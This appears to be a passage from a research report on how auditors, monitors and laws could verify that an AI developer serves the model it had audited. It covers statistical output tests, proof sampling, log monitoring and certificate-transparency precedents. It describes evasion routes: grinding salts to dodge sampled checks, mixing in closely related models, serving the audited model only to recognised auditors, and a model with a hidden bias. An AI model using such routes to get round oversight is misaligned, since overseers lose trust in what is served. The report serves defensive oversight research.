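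Without an outside source of random numbers, software can derive the selection from a hash of the committed data, as proofs of inference do. But the developer can then change something irrelevant, such as a salt, and try again until the selection misses the bad parts. Song allows for 2^64 attempts. If half of the pieces are bad, 105 random samples all miss them with probability 2^−105, and 2^64 attempts raise the developer's chance to about 2^−41, or less than one in a trillion. FlashProve-Next takes 105 samples from each of three groups, for a total of 315 in the default setting. When the random seed comes from outside, Song uses only 153 samples, but with a less strict limit on the chance of cheating.

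Rerunning a random sample also exposes private conversations, because the inspector needs the full text of 299 users' prompts. The developer could encrypt the prompts for a trusted execution environment that reruns them and reports only whether the answers match. Users who check their own answers with a proof avoid this problem, because their software already has the prompt and the reply.

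## Testing the served model from outside

Attestation, proofs and reruns all need the developer's help, but a statistical test needs only the public product. The tester gives the same prompts to the product and to a trusted copy of A, then checks whether both sets of answers could have come from one model. Models choose words partly at random, so one differing answer doesn't prove that the models differ, but a consistent difference across hundreds of answers is harder to attribute to chance.

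### Comparing two sets of answers

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, measure how alike two answers are by counting the positions where both have the same token. Suppose A and the product each answer one prompt twice:

```
From A:            red fox ran     red fox hid
From the product:  red dog ran     red dog hid
```

1. Compare answers from the same source. The two from A match in two positions, and so do the two from the product.
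2. Compare answers from different sources. The four possible pairs match in 2, 1, 1 and 2 positions, an average of 1.5.
3. Add the two same-source averages and subtract twice the mixed average. This gives 2 + 2 − 2 × 1.5 = 1. If one model wrote everything, the score would be zero on average.
4. Shuffle the answers into two new groups, recompute the score, and see how often chance alone produces one this high.

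There are three ways to split these four answers into pairs, and two of them give a score of 1, so the example is no evidence of a swap. With hundreds of answers, the tester can raise an alarm when the real score is higher than 95% of the shuffled scores. This would falsely flag an honest provider about 5% of the time.

A test's power is the share of real differences it catches. Gao and colleagues used 25 snippets of Wikipedia as prompts, with about ten answers to each, and reached a median power of 77.4% against compressed and watermarked models. In the summer of 2024, they also tested 31 commercial services offering Llama models, at a cost of less than a dollar per check. Eleven of the services gave answers that differed from those of Meta's released weights.

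In an experiment resembling the A/B case, they trained a small Llama model further on 1,000 examples. After only 42 training steps, the test detected the change more than half the time, even when the new examples were computer code and the test prompts came from Wikipedia. A month of extra training would therefore probably leave traces in answers on unrelated subjects.

### Which substitutions escape

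Cai and colleagues tried several text-only methods for telling a model from its compressed copy. A program trained to recognise writing style had told different models apart with about 98% accuracy in earlier research, but here its accuracy was close to 50%, which is chance. Scores on the MMLU knowledge test were also too similar to be much help, with Llama 3 70B getting 78.2% and its compressed copy 77.8%. Switching off the random choice of words didn't produce matching text, because different hardware and software round numbers differently.

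Gao and colleagues' test also failed when a provider mixed the two models. When 20% of the answers came from a compressed copy, the test raised an alarm about 5% of the time, the same rate as for an honest provider.

Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *API-TAIL*, designed a test for such mixtures. It looks for individual answers that A would have been unlikely to write:

1. The tester sends 200 different prompts and keeps one answer to each.
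2. They run each answer through a trusted copy of A, which gives every token a probability. A token's surprise is higher when its probability is lower. The score for the answer is

   z = (total surprise − expected surprise) / standard deviation

3. They adjust the temperature, which controls how random A's word choice is, until the 200 scores balance around zero. This absorbs honest settings that shift all the answers together.
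4. They count the answers that still score above 3 and raise an alarm if there are too many. The limit comes from simulated honest audits under 16 to 19 legitimate settings, and was between five and eight answers out of 200.

Mei and colleagues checked the test on 26 services that they classed as honest, running two open models. The highest false-alarm rate at any of them was 6.9%. They then simulated a provider that took 10% of its answers from another model. Some results for Qwen3.8-27B, one of the two models, were:

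| Substitute | Caught with short answers | Caught with longer answers |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, from another family | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash, a smaller sibling | 83% | 99% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, the previous release, from an outside provider | 33% | 69% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, from the developer's own platform | 42% | 0% |

In the last case, the test caught at most 7% of swaps with longer answers, even when it used 400 requests and a quarter of the answers came from the old release. This is discouraging for the A/B case, because B is also closely related to A. The older tests did worse. Mei and colleagues applied the same allowance for honest settings to Gao and colleagues' test and to a rank-based test, which *DiFR* (2025) describes as comparing one answer with about 100 from a trusted copy. On short answers, neither caught the main substitutes at 10%.

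### Honest changes that look like swaps

*Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (Miao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) audits resellers, also called relays, with trivial requests, such as picking a letter, number or colour from a list. Some answers come up more often than others, and which ones do depends on the model. An audit asks five such questions 50 times each and compares the replies with 1,000 stored replies per question, mostly from the developers' official services. It doesn't require access to the model's weights and costs between 0.3 and 4.8 cents.

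Miao and colleagues tested all 240 ways of substituting one of 16 models for another. For the four models they examined most closely, the audit was correct more than 99.5% of the time on average. They set it to wrongly flag an honest relay in 5% of cases. The honest case counts for only a sixteenth of the average accuracy, so a false-alarm rate of almost 8% would still be consistent with the 99.5% figure.

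Changing a model's settings without changing the model caused many more false alarms. After a moderate change, such as asking for lowercase answers, the audit rejected DeepSeek Flash at least 99% of the time. After a large change, such as adding a persona, it rejected GPT-6 Sol every time. Claude Sonnet 5.5 had fewer false alarms, but some minor changes still caused them in up to 31% of audits. Mei and colleagues had a similar result with a service that openly adds its own system prompt. Their test flagged the service in 79% of audits with short answers and 99% with longer ones.

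*CertClaim* (2026) traces this weakness to tests that compare a service with one reference configuration. An alarm shows that the product behaves differently, but not whether the cause is the weights or something else in the serving configuration, so a developer that has swapped the weights can blame the system prompt. An auditor may care about both kinds of change, since a new system prompt can also make a product less safe.

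### OpenAI's fingerprint field

A developer could make outside testing easier by labelling its answers. OpenAI's API has returned a short string called system_fingerprint, which OpenAI says identifies the configuration behind a response. In *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations*, Ristea and Mavroudis (2026) tested whether the string could identify a model over time. Between 11 March and 10 May 2026, they collected 69,600 of these strings, 11,600 for each of six model names. They used the same account, prompt and settings throughout, so any variation had to come from OpenAI's side.

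| Model name, steadiest first | Share of the most common fingerprint | Different fingerprints |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-4o-2024-05-13 | 18.8% | 37 |
| gpt-4o-2024-11-20 | 14.8% | 77 |
| gpt-4o | 10.4% | 137 |
| gpt-4o-2024-08-06 | 10.2% | 129 |
| gpt-4.1-2025-04-14 | 8.4% | 163 |
| gpt-4.1 | 7.2% | 223 |

Dated model names are supposed to refer to fixed versions, but even the most stable of them had 37 fingerprints in two months. Ristea and Mavroudis concluded that no endpoint's fingerprint was stable enough to identify what an evaluation had tested. The fingerprint may also change with the hardware or serving software, so this doesn't show that OpenAI was changing the weights. OpenAI has since marked the fingerprint field as deprecated and left it out of its newer API.

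### What the log and the tests give each other

Suppose a tester finds that Example-3's answers in June differ from its answers in March. Without a log, the developer can reply that it never promised to keep the model the same. Ristea and Mavroudis write that in April 2025 an update made GPT-4o unusually agreeable, and OpenAI withdrew the update within four days. The model's name didn't change, so researchers who had tested it days earlier couldn't tell whether their findings still held.

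A log gives the tester a dated claim to test. If the developer has signed a statement that weights 7be2 and configuration 40fd were in service from March to June, a change in the model's behaviour during those months needs explaining. A new configuration hash logged in the same week as the change would suggest an innocent cause, and the auditor could ask to see the files. If neither hash changed, the remaining explanations are chance, a change in hardware or software outside the configuration, or a false entry.

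The tests give the log's readers evidence that the developer didn't supply. Anyone with an account can start testing without permission. A test with a 5% false-alarm rate will flag about five of every hundred products that do serve the logged model, so one alarm shouldn't count as proof. Requiring a second alarm on fresh prompts would reduce chance alarms to about one in 400, though it wouldn't remove those caused by an unfamiliar system prompt. Two alarms would be a good reason to demand a rerun or an inspection.

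### Where the reference answers come from

Gao and colleagues could download Llama, and Miao and colleagues could treat the official service as genuine because they suspected only the reseller. Neither approach works when the suspect is the developer of a closed model. If auditors collect reference answers through the developer's API, the developer can serve B from the start, and the later comparison will find no difference.

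When the auditors visit to compute the weights hash and have A running on their own computer, they can give it a secret set of prompts and keep the answers as a reference. Miao and colleagues' full reference set is only 5,000 short replies. The auditors would have to use the same serving configuration as the public product to avoid the false alarms described above. The tail test needs the weights each time, so the organisation holding the escrowed copy would have to run it.

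*Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) proposes preparing the model instead. Some products show a short summary of the model's reasoning beside the answer. An auditor with a secret key trains a small adapter that makes these summaries favour certain words, and can later check any published summary for the pattern. The developer has to take part, and could still write the summary with A and the answer with B. The scheme also defines a model by its family and size, so it wasn't built to distinguish A from a retrained version of A.

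Even with perfect reference answers, a test covers only the prompts the tester chose. If B has learned to favour one political party and otherwise answers like A, testing it on Wikipedia snippets will not reveal the difference. Gao and colleagues' result on further training suggests that such a change may still be detectable, since narrow training often affects other answers, but a developer could train B to match A on ordinary prompts. *AgentProv* (2026) compares which tools a model chooses when it acts as an agent, instead of comparing its wording. That may be closer to what an auditor cares about, although the test would still miss a hidden goal that affects none of its tasks.

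### When the developer recognises the auditors

A developer can also pass every test by serving the logged model only to the auditors' accounts. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues, 2026) cites a similar case that Reuters reported in 2025. Meta tracked the search terms that Japanese regulators used to look for scam advertisements in its public ad library. It then ran the same searches and deleted the scam ads that turned up, so the regulators saw a cleaner site without Meta having to check all its advertisers.

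*Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) suggests that more data or computing may make some audits possible when a company refuses access to its model. More data won't help here, because even a million answers from A provide no information about B.

Ristea and Mavroudis advise testers to blend in by varying their accounts, locations, IP addresses and usage patterns. They also suggest dividing the prompts into a public set, which anyone can use to repeat the check, and a secret set that changes over time. If the secret prompts show a change and the public ones don't, the developer has probably adapted to the public set.

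Godinot and colleagues study the simpler problem of whether a program that makes yes-or-no decisions treats two groups fairly. Their main remedy is to hide the audit questions in a larger set, all of which the provider must answer. This wouldn't solve the A/B case, because a developer with two models could answer the whole set with A. But they also suggest getting some answers separately, such as through the provider's public API, and comparing them with those given to the declared auditor. For a language model, the auditor could run Gao and colleagues' test on the two sets of answers without needing a trusted copy of A. A difference between the sets would be evidence that the developer sends auditors to A and everyone else to B.

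### Pooling answers from ordinary users

Testing would be hardest to detect if ordinary users donated their conversations, because the developer wouldn't know in advance which customers would do so. The tail test suits donated conversations well because it needs only one answer to each prompt, and Mei and colleagues tried it on prompts from real chats. Gao and colleagues' test is less suitable because it needs many answers to the same prompt, and a developer could easily notice 250 customers sending the same 25 snippets of Wikipedia.

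Volunteers who donate conversations would have to start fresh ones with default settings, because a chat product may remember earlier conversations or follow a user's personal instructions, both of which change its answers. They would also have to show someone the text, so they would hold back sensitive conversations.

A rival could donate invented answers to the pool. If the limit is eight unusual answers out of 200, nine invented ones would be enough to accuse an honest developer. Signed receipts would prevent this, but the developer has to issue them. For a closed model, the tail test also needs someone with access to the weights. Pooling therefore works best with a developer that has already agreed to some oversight. Without that agreement, testers can still compare the auditors' answers with the public's, but they must rely on the donors' honesty.

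If 10% of users get B, a pool of 200 donated answers, one from each donor, will contain about 20 from B. But a pool, like random checks of proofs, would miss a swap aimed at one journalist. That journalist would do better to have 200 of their own answers tested.

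## Who would watch the log and who could require it

Someone has to compare the developer's logged claims about a product with the results of outside tests, which can show that the product has changed. This is a job for monitors, who read every new entry in the log. Witnesses check only that the log has grown without changes to earlier entries.

### Who can recognise a false entry

The owner of a domain can usually tell when a certificate for it was issued without permission. Google knows which certificates it has ordered for google.com, so any other certificate under that name is either a forgotten order or an unauthorized one. Treitz (2026), in *Accountability in Certificate Transparency and Variants*, points out that hired monitors depend on this knowledge, because they can find every new certificate for google.com but only Google can tell which ones are unauthorized.

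This works because the owner and the certificate authority are separate parties, and the owner wants to find mistakes that the authority may want to hide. In a model log, the developer fills both roles, since it knows which weights it meant to release and also makes the entries.

A company can watch the log for entries made by a rogue insider. Suppose an employee uses the company's signing key to log checkpoint B under the name Example-3. The release team has a list of the hashes it approved, and a short program can compare this list with every new entry in the company's name. An insider who puts B on the servers without logging it is harder to catch, because the log then contains nothing unusual. To find the swap, the company would have to hash the weights on its own servers from time to time.

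If the company's leadership ordered the swap, the same program would find nothing wrong, because B's hash would be on the approved list. Users can read the entry but cannot tell whether 7be2 is the hash of the model the auditors tested.

The audit report field partly solves this, because an auditor knows which reports it has written and which weights they cover. It can search the log for its own name, much as Google searches for google.com, and object if a developer attaches its report to the hash of B. If the log's rules require the auditor's signature on any entry that cites a report, every reader can spot a false claim. But if the developer logs A and serves B, the auditor has no reason to object because the entry for A is correct.

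*Certificate Transparency with Privacy* (2017) notes that a log operator who deletes an entry leaves cryptographic proof of the deletion, whereas a suspicious certificate is not conclusive proof of misbehaviour. Suspicious entries in a model log would be similarly inconclusive. If the entry for B had no audit report, a monitor would have reason to ask the developer why, but there may be an innocent explanation.

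### Symantec in 2015 and Fina in 2025

On 14 September 2015, a certificate authority owned by the security company Symantec issued a precertificate for google.com that Google hadn't requested. *Improved Digital Certificate Security* (Somogyi and Eijdenberg, 2015) reported four days later that Google had found it in the logs. Since January, Chrome had required authorities to log certificates of this type, called extended validation certificates, which involve stricter identity checks. The precertificate came from an internal test and was valid for only one day. Google had no reason to believe users had been at risk.

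Symantec then disclosed 23 test certificates it had issued without the domain owners' knowledge, covering five organisations. *Sustaining Digital Certificate Security* (Sleevi, 2015) says Google found several more using only the logs and "a few minutes of work". Symantec audited itself again and announced another 164 certificates for 76 domains, plus 2,458 for unregistered domains. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, dates the practice back to April 2009, so it had lasted more than six years.

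Opera, another browser company, also had certificates on Symantec's list and learned about them from others the following week, according to its *Misissued certificates*. Sleevi argued that Google might have discovered the problem sooner if Symantec had been required to log its ordinary certificates too.

About a decade later, Fina, a Croatian certificate authority, made a similar mistake when it issued twelve certificates for the internet address 1.1.1.1 between February 2024 and August 2025. The address belongs to a Cloudflare service that looks up the numerical addresses of websites. Cloudflare's *Addressing the unauthorized issuance of multiple TLS certificates for 1.1.1.1* (2025) explains that Fina had entered the address by mistake during internal testing. Fina had submitted the certificates to public logs, but Cloudflare didn't learn of them until September 2025, more than 18 months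 after Fina issued the first one.

Even Cloudflare, which runs certificate logs and a monitor that warns customers about certificates they didn't order, did not watch the logs well. Its monitor didn't send alerts for certificates issued to IP addresses. It also had too many names and certificates for its staff to review by hand, and it hadn't turned on alerts for all its domains because they were so noisy.

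Outsiders noticed the problem first, and somebody posted about a certificate on the forum Hacker News on 1 September. Cloudflare's staff misjudged two reports sent to its security programme over the next two days, and the company responded only after a report appeared on a public mailing list on 3 September. That day, *Incident Report* (Zhang, 2025) listed three of the certificates that were still valid. By the following evening, other volunteers had found a suspicious certificate for an address assigned to Oracle and several for private network addresses.

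Microsoft blocked the certificates about nine hours after Cloudflare declared an incident, and Fina revoked the last of them the next morning. Cloudflare found no evidence that anyone had used them to impersonate its service, but it called the detection "a lucky one". Most programs that look up addresses don't require certificates to be in a log, so they would have accepted these even if Fina hadn't logged them.

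A model log would be much easier to read than a certificate log. Authorities issue tens of millions of certificates a day, according to Treitz, whereas one person could look through ten new model entries in one sitting. Monitors could still miss entries, as Cloudflare did, for instance if they watched a developer's main products but ignored its phone app.

Treitz considers a different failure, in which a dishonest monitor "sleeps" on a rogue certificate by neither telling the owner nor blaming the authority. Outsiders may be unable to tell this monitor from one that found nothing. The rules of a model log could make sleeping riskier by requiring each monitor to sign a weekly statement of how far it had read and which entries it had questioned.

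Users can also help monitors. Chrome users who opt in send Google a random selection of the log receipts they encounter, and Google checks that the logs contain the corresponding certificates. In a formal analysis, Treitz shows that this check can identify a dishonest authority even if the log operator is also dishonest, as long as the monitor doing the check is trustworthy. But the receipts reveal which websites people visited. Users of an attested AI service could similarly forward the weights hashes that their software received. A hash would reveal much less than a list of websites because it contains nothing from the conversation.

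### Cloudflare's checks on WhatsApp's key log

Companies can also ask an outside firm to check the log for them. *Verifiable Light-Weight Monitoring for Certificate Transparency Logs* (2017) explains that such services arose because domain owners who wanted quick warnings had to run a monitor continuously and download entire logs. Cloudflare does similar work for WhatsApp's directory of encryption keys.

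When Joe writes to Alice on WhatsApp, his phone gets her public key from the company's directory. If an attacker replaced her key in the directory, Joe would unknowingly encrypt his message for the attacker. WhatsApp therefore records each new version of the directory in an append-only log. Meunier and Galicer, in *Cloudflare helps verify the security of end-to-end encrypted messages*, explain how Cloudflare checks these versions:

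1. WhatsApp sends Cloudflare a version number, the root hash of the previous version and the root hash of the new one.
2. Cloudflare checks that the numbers are consecutive and that it hasn't seen the new root before. It then signs the version with the date and time.
3. Later, Cloudflare downloads the changes and recomputes the tree to confirm that the new version follows correctly from the old one.

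Anyone can repeat these checks, because WhatsApp publishes the proofs. But Cloudflare sees only hashes, so it can't tell whether a key belongs to Alice, and her phone has to check that. A firm that checked a model log in the same way could show that the developer had kept the record properly, but not that 7be2 was the audited model.

Meunier and Galicer don't say whether WhatsApp pays for the checks. If a developer hired such a firm to check its model log, the firm would have a commercial reason to avoid accusing its client. Cloudflare also keeps the log of software and models for WhatsApp's Private Processing, so Meta already relies on one company for both the checks and that log. A model log should have at least one monitor that the developer neither chose nor pays.

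### Who might watch a model log

Several groups could act as monitors, but they would have very different evidence to compare with an entry.

| Monitor | What they could compare with the log | Access they would need |
|---|---|---|
| Auditors | The hash they computed and the reports they wrote | The weights, at least during the test |
| Government institutes | Hashes of the weights on servers | A legal right to inspect |
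| Employees | The hash that the serving software loads | What their job already gives them |
| Large customers | Attestations, proofs and saved answers | A contract that provides for them |
| Rivals | The developer's claims and the product's behaviour | An account, if the terms allow testing |
| Journalists | Announcements, leaks and what sources tell them | The public log and good sources |

Auditors have their reputations at stake. If a developer advertises an auditor's report on one model but releases a different one that causes an accident, people will blame the auditor too. But auditors usually need the developer's permission to test a model, and one who complains in public may not be invited back. Anthropic's *voluntary commitments* name the UK AI Security Institute, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the research organisation METR among its outside testers. All three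 could compare the hashes of the models they tested with the log, if Anthropic kept one and gave them the hashes in a form they could verify.

Government institutes don't depend on developers for income, and checking companies' claims could be part of their job. They would need a power to inspect, and *SoK* (Hicks, 2023) offers a precedent. The British office that audits official requests for telephone and internet records can require telecom operators to give whatever help its audits need, possibly including computer systems. An AI institute with this power could require a developer to let it hash the weights on the developer's servers. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) proposed comparing a model's hash at training, evaluation and deployment, and estimated that the technology was one to four years away. However, a government that had pressed a company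 to alter its model would be a poor monitor of the result.

An employee who runs the servers may need no new access to check the log. They can look up the hash in the company's deployment software and compare it with the public log within minutes. They would probably report a mismatch out of conscience, since they could lose their job for it. The leadership could restrict knowledge of the swap to a few loyal people, but because of the log, any of them who changed their mind would have a specific false statement to report.

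Large customers have a more ordinary reason to watch the log: an unannounced change can break their products. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) found that the model name deepseek-chat had referred to ten successive releases over nineteen months. A bank that had tested one of these releases would want to know when the next arrived. Customers can also collect evidence about their own case, which Hicks considers important. When Britain cancelled school exams in 2020, an algorithm awarded grades that looked normal for each school as a whole, but pupils could show that it had treated them badly by comparing their grades with their teachers' predictions. Signed answers could give a bank similar evidence, though it would probably notice changes in its own application long before any change in how the model handles questions about pathogens.

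Rivals have the skill and a commercial interest in exposing a swap, but developers' terms of service can restrict their testing. Abraham and Bucknall read the terms of six of nine developers as restricting benchmarking. Cohere's terms do so explicitly, while the other five have broader bans on competing uses that could cover it. In July 2025 Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access to its API under such a ban, and press reports mentioned benchmarking among Anthropic's concerns. Abraham and Bucknall want regulators to protect people who test models in good faith for public-interest research. They suggest limiting this protection to non-commercial work, so it would help academics but probably not rivals.

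A journalist who sees that a developer logged new weights a week after an audit can ask the company why. Journalists can't check a hash against secret weights, but they can publish an employee's account and get other people to look. Their interest may fade after one story, so they are better at following up a tip than at reading the log every week. Volunteers like those who investigated Fina would be valuable for that routine reading, which requires access only to the log.

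Embedded evaluators might have the access that most other monitors lack. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, committed the company to hosting third-party evaluators, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would match this. To find a swap, the evaluators would have to choose servers without warning, hash the loaded weights with their own software and compare the results with that day's log entry. They would also need the right to publish a mismatch without the company's approval. Evaluators who could test new models but not inspect the servers would know little more about the A/B case than ordinary auditors do. People who work inside a company for months may become reluctant to embarrass it, so the organisations that send evaluators should rotate them.

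### How browsers made logging compulsory

Certificate logging became universal because browsers began to refuse unlogged certificates. Visitors to a website that uses one get a full-page warning in browsers that enforce logging, as SecurityWeek reported when the general rule took effect. Chrome's policy doesn't treat issuing an unlogged certificate as an offence.

Google introduced the logging requirement in stages. It applied to extended validation certificates from January 2015 and to all new Symantec certificates from June 2016. In October 2016, Chrome's developers announced plans to extend it to every certificate authority that browsers trust. They postponed the change, partly to give other browsers time, and it applied to certificates issued after April 2018. Treitz found that Chrome, Edge, Firefox, Safari and Brave now all enforce logging.

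Hicks observes that this gives browser makers most of the power, because only they can block an authority that the logs have exposed. They can use that power because certificates are easy to replace. If browsers reject one authority's certificate, the website can get one from another authority without visitors noticing. Models are harder to replace. A company that has built its product around Example-3 can't quickly switch to a rival's model, so refusing an unlogged model could hurt the customer more than the developer.

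### Who could refuse an unlogged model

Client software is the closest equivalent to a browser. Phones that use Apple's or WhatsApp's private AI services already block requests to servers running unlisted software, but in each case the same company controls both the phone's check and the service. A code editor that offers models from several developers would be more independent. It could warn users when a model has no log entry, or when the server can't show that it runs the logged weights, but it might then lose users to editors without warnings. Chrome's developers had a similar reason to want other browsers to join them.

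Cloud marketplaces, which sell access to many developers' models, could refuse to list models that aren't in the log. Where they handle the weights, they could also hash them on arrival. Abraham and Bucknall examined seven hosts and found that one, Replicate, already identifies each deployment by a hash of its content and keeps old versions available. Customers can ask for the same version again, but they have to trust that Replicate runs the version they requested.

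Each marketplace would need its own log entries, because the same model name can mean different things on different sites. Anthropic retired Claude 3 Haiku from its own API on 20 April 2026, but Amazon's service listed it until 10 September. By default, Microsoft's service applies content filters to OpenAI's models that OpenAI's API doesn't have. Only one of the seven hosts, Together AI, disclosed the number format for individual models. A marketplace rule would also not cover the developer's own app and API, where B might be running.

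Large buyers could make logging a condition of their contracts, and governments buy enough software for such a condition to matter. In Bicakci's system for grant agencies, anyone with the agency's list of approved hashes can check the record of a decision and confirm that the server loaded the approved model, prompt and scoring rules. But a developer could run one model for the agency and another for the public, so the contract would have to cover the public product too.

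A regulator could impose the rule on every product at once. Hicks doubts that this would be enough, since regulators aren't the people harmed by a faulty system, and companies may treat fines as a cost of business. He cites research on English local authorities, which had to publish datasets after the government abolished their formal audits. Accountability weakened, because the data came with little context and citizens lacked the time and resources to analyse it. A law that required a model log but didn't fund anyone to read it could have the same result.

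In June 2026 Anthropic proposed stronger powers for governments in its *Advanced AI Framework* (2026), which addresses mainly the US federal government. The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments* reports that governments could block models that pose a significant risk of catastrophic harm and impose fines tied to a company's global revenue. The rules would cover models trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations, from companies with over $500 million in AI revenue or over $1 billion in AI research spending. Developers would have to test their models, publish summaries of the results and submit to independent evaluation. If a government could also block a model whose identity the developer hadn't logged, it would have a power much like the browser's.

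### What a legal duty would have to say

The EU's Code of Practice accepts a web address instead of a hash for a model offered as a service. The address stays the same when the developer replaces one model with another.

Abraham and Bucknall identify another gap. Rules on AI often require new disclosures or tests after a "material" or "substantial" change without clearly defining either term. The European Commission's guidelines do give a threshold based on computing power, but it mostly concerns fine-tuning. A developer could switch off a classifier or rewrite the system prompt with almost no computing. Abraham and Bucknall propose three more specific triggers:

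- If a change gives the model a dangerous new ability, or greatly alters its abilities or refusals, the developer has to evaluate it again in full.
- If answers to a fixed set of prompts drift beyond a threshold, the developer has to update its documentation.
- If the developer changes a component such as the system prompt, a classifier or a routing rule, it has to log and disclose the change within a set period.

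The third trigger would suit a model log best, because nobody has to measure the model's behaviour to know that the duty applies. The first two depend on test questions, and a developer could tune the model to pass the tests while its other answers changed.

Current practice falls well short of this. Seven of the nine developers in the study published safety scores, but only Anthropic named the exact version it had tested, and some of its dangerous-capability results came from other internal versions. None of the developers gave outsiders a way to confirm that an answer from the API came from the evaluated system. One of the two researchers did all the scoring, and the other checked the evidence. The study covers only public disclosures, so a regulator may know more.

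The same test applies to American state measures such as California's SB 53 and SB 813, Illinois' SB 315 and New York's RAISE Act. A law would address the A/B case only if it made the developer record the exact weights and configuration that the auditors tested, and let someone outside the company compare that record with what the servers run. *The Invisible Editorial Layer* (2026) suggests that servers could attest to their weights and settings, which authorised auditors could then check against the behaviour that the developer had declared.

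A law could require every safety report to cite the log entry for the model it describes. A duty to publish the report wouldn't be enough, because the report might not identify the exact version tested. OpenAI's report on GPT-5, for example, gives detailed results for models named gpt-5-thinking and gpt-5-main. Customers could request a dated version called gpt-5-2025-08-07, but Abraham and Bucknall found that the report doesn't identify which dated version produced the results.
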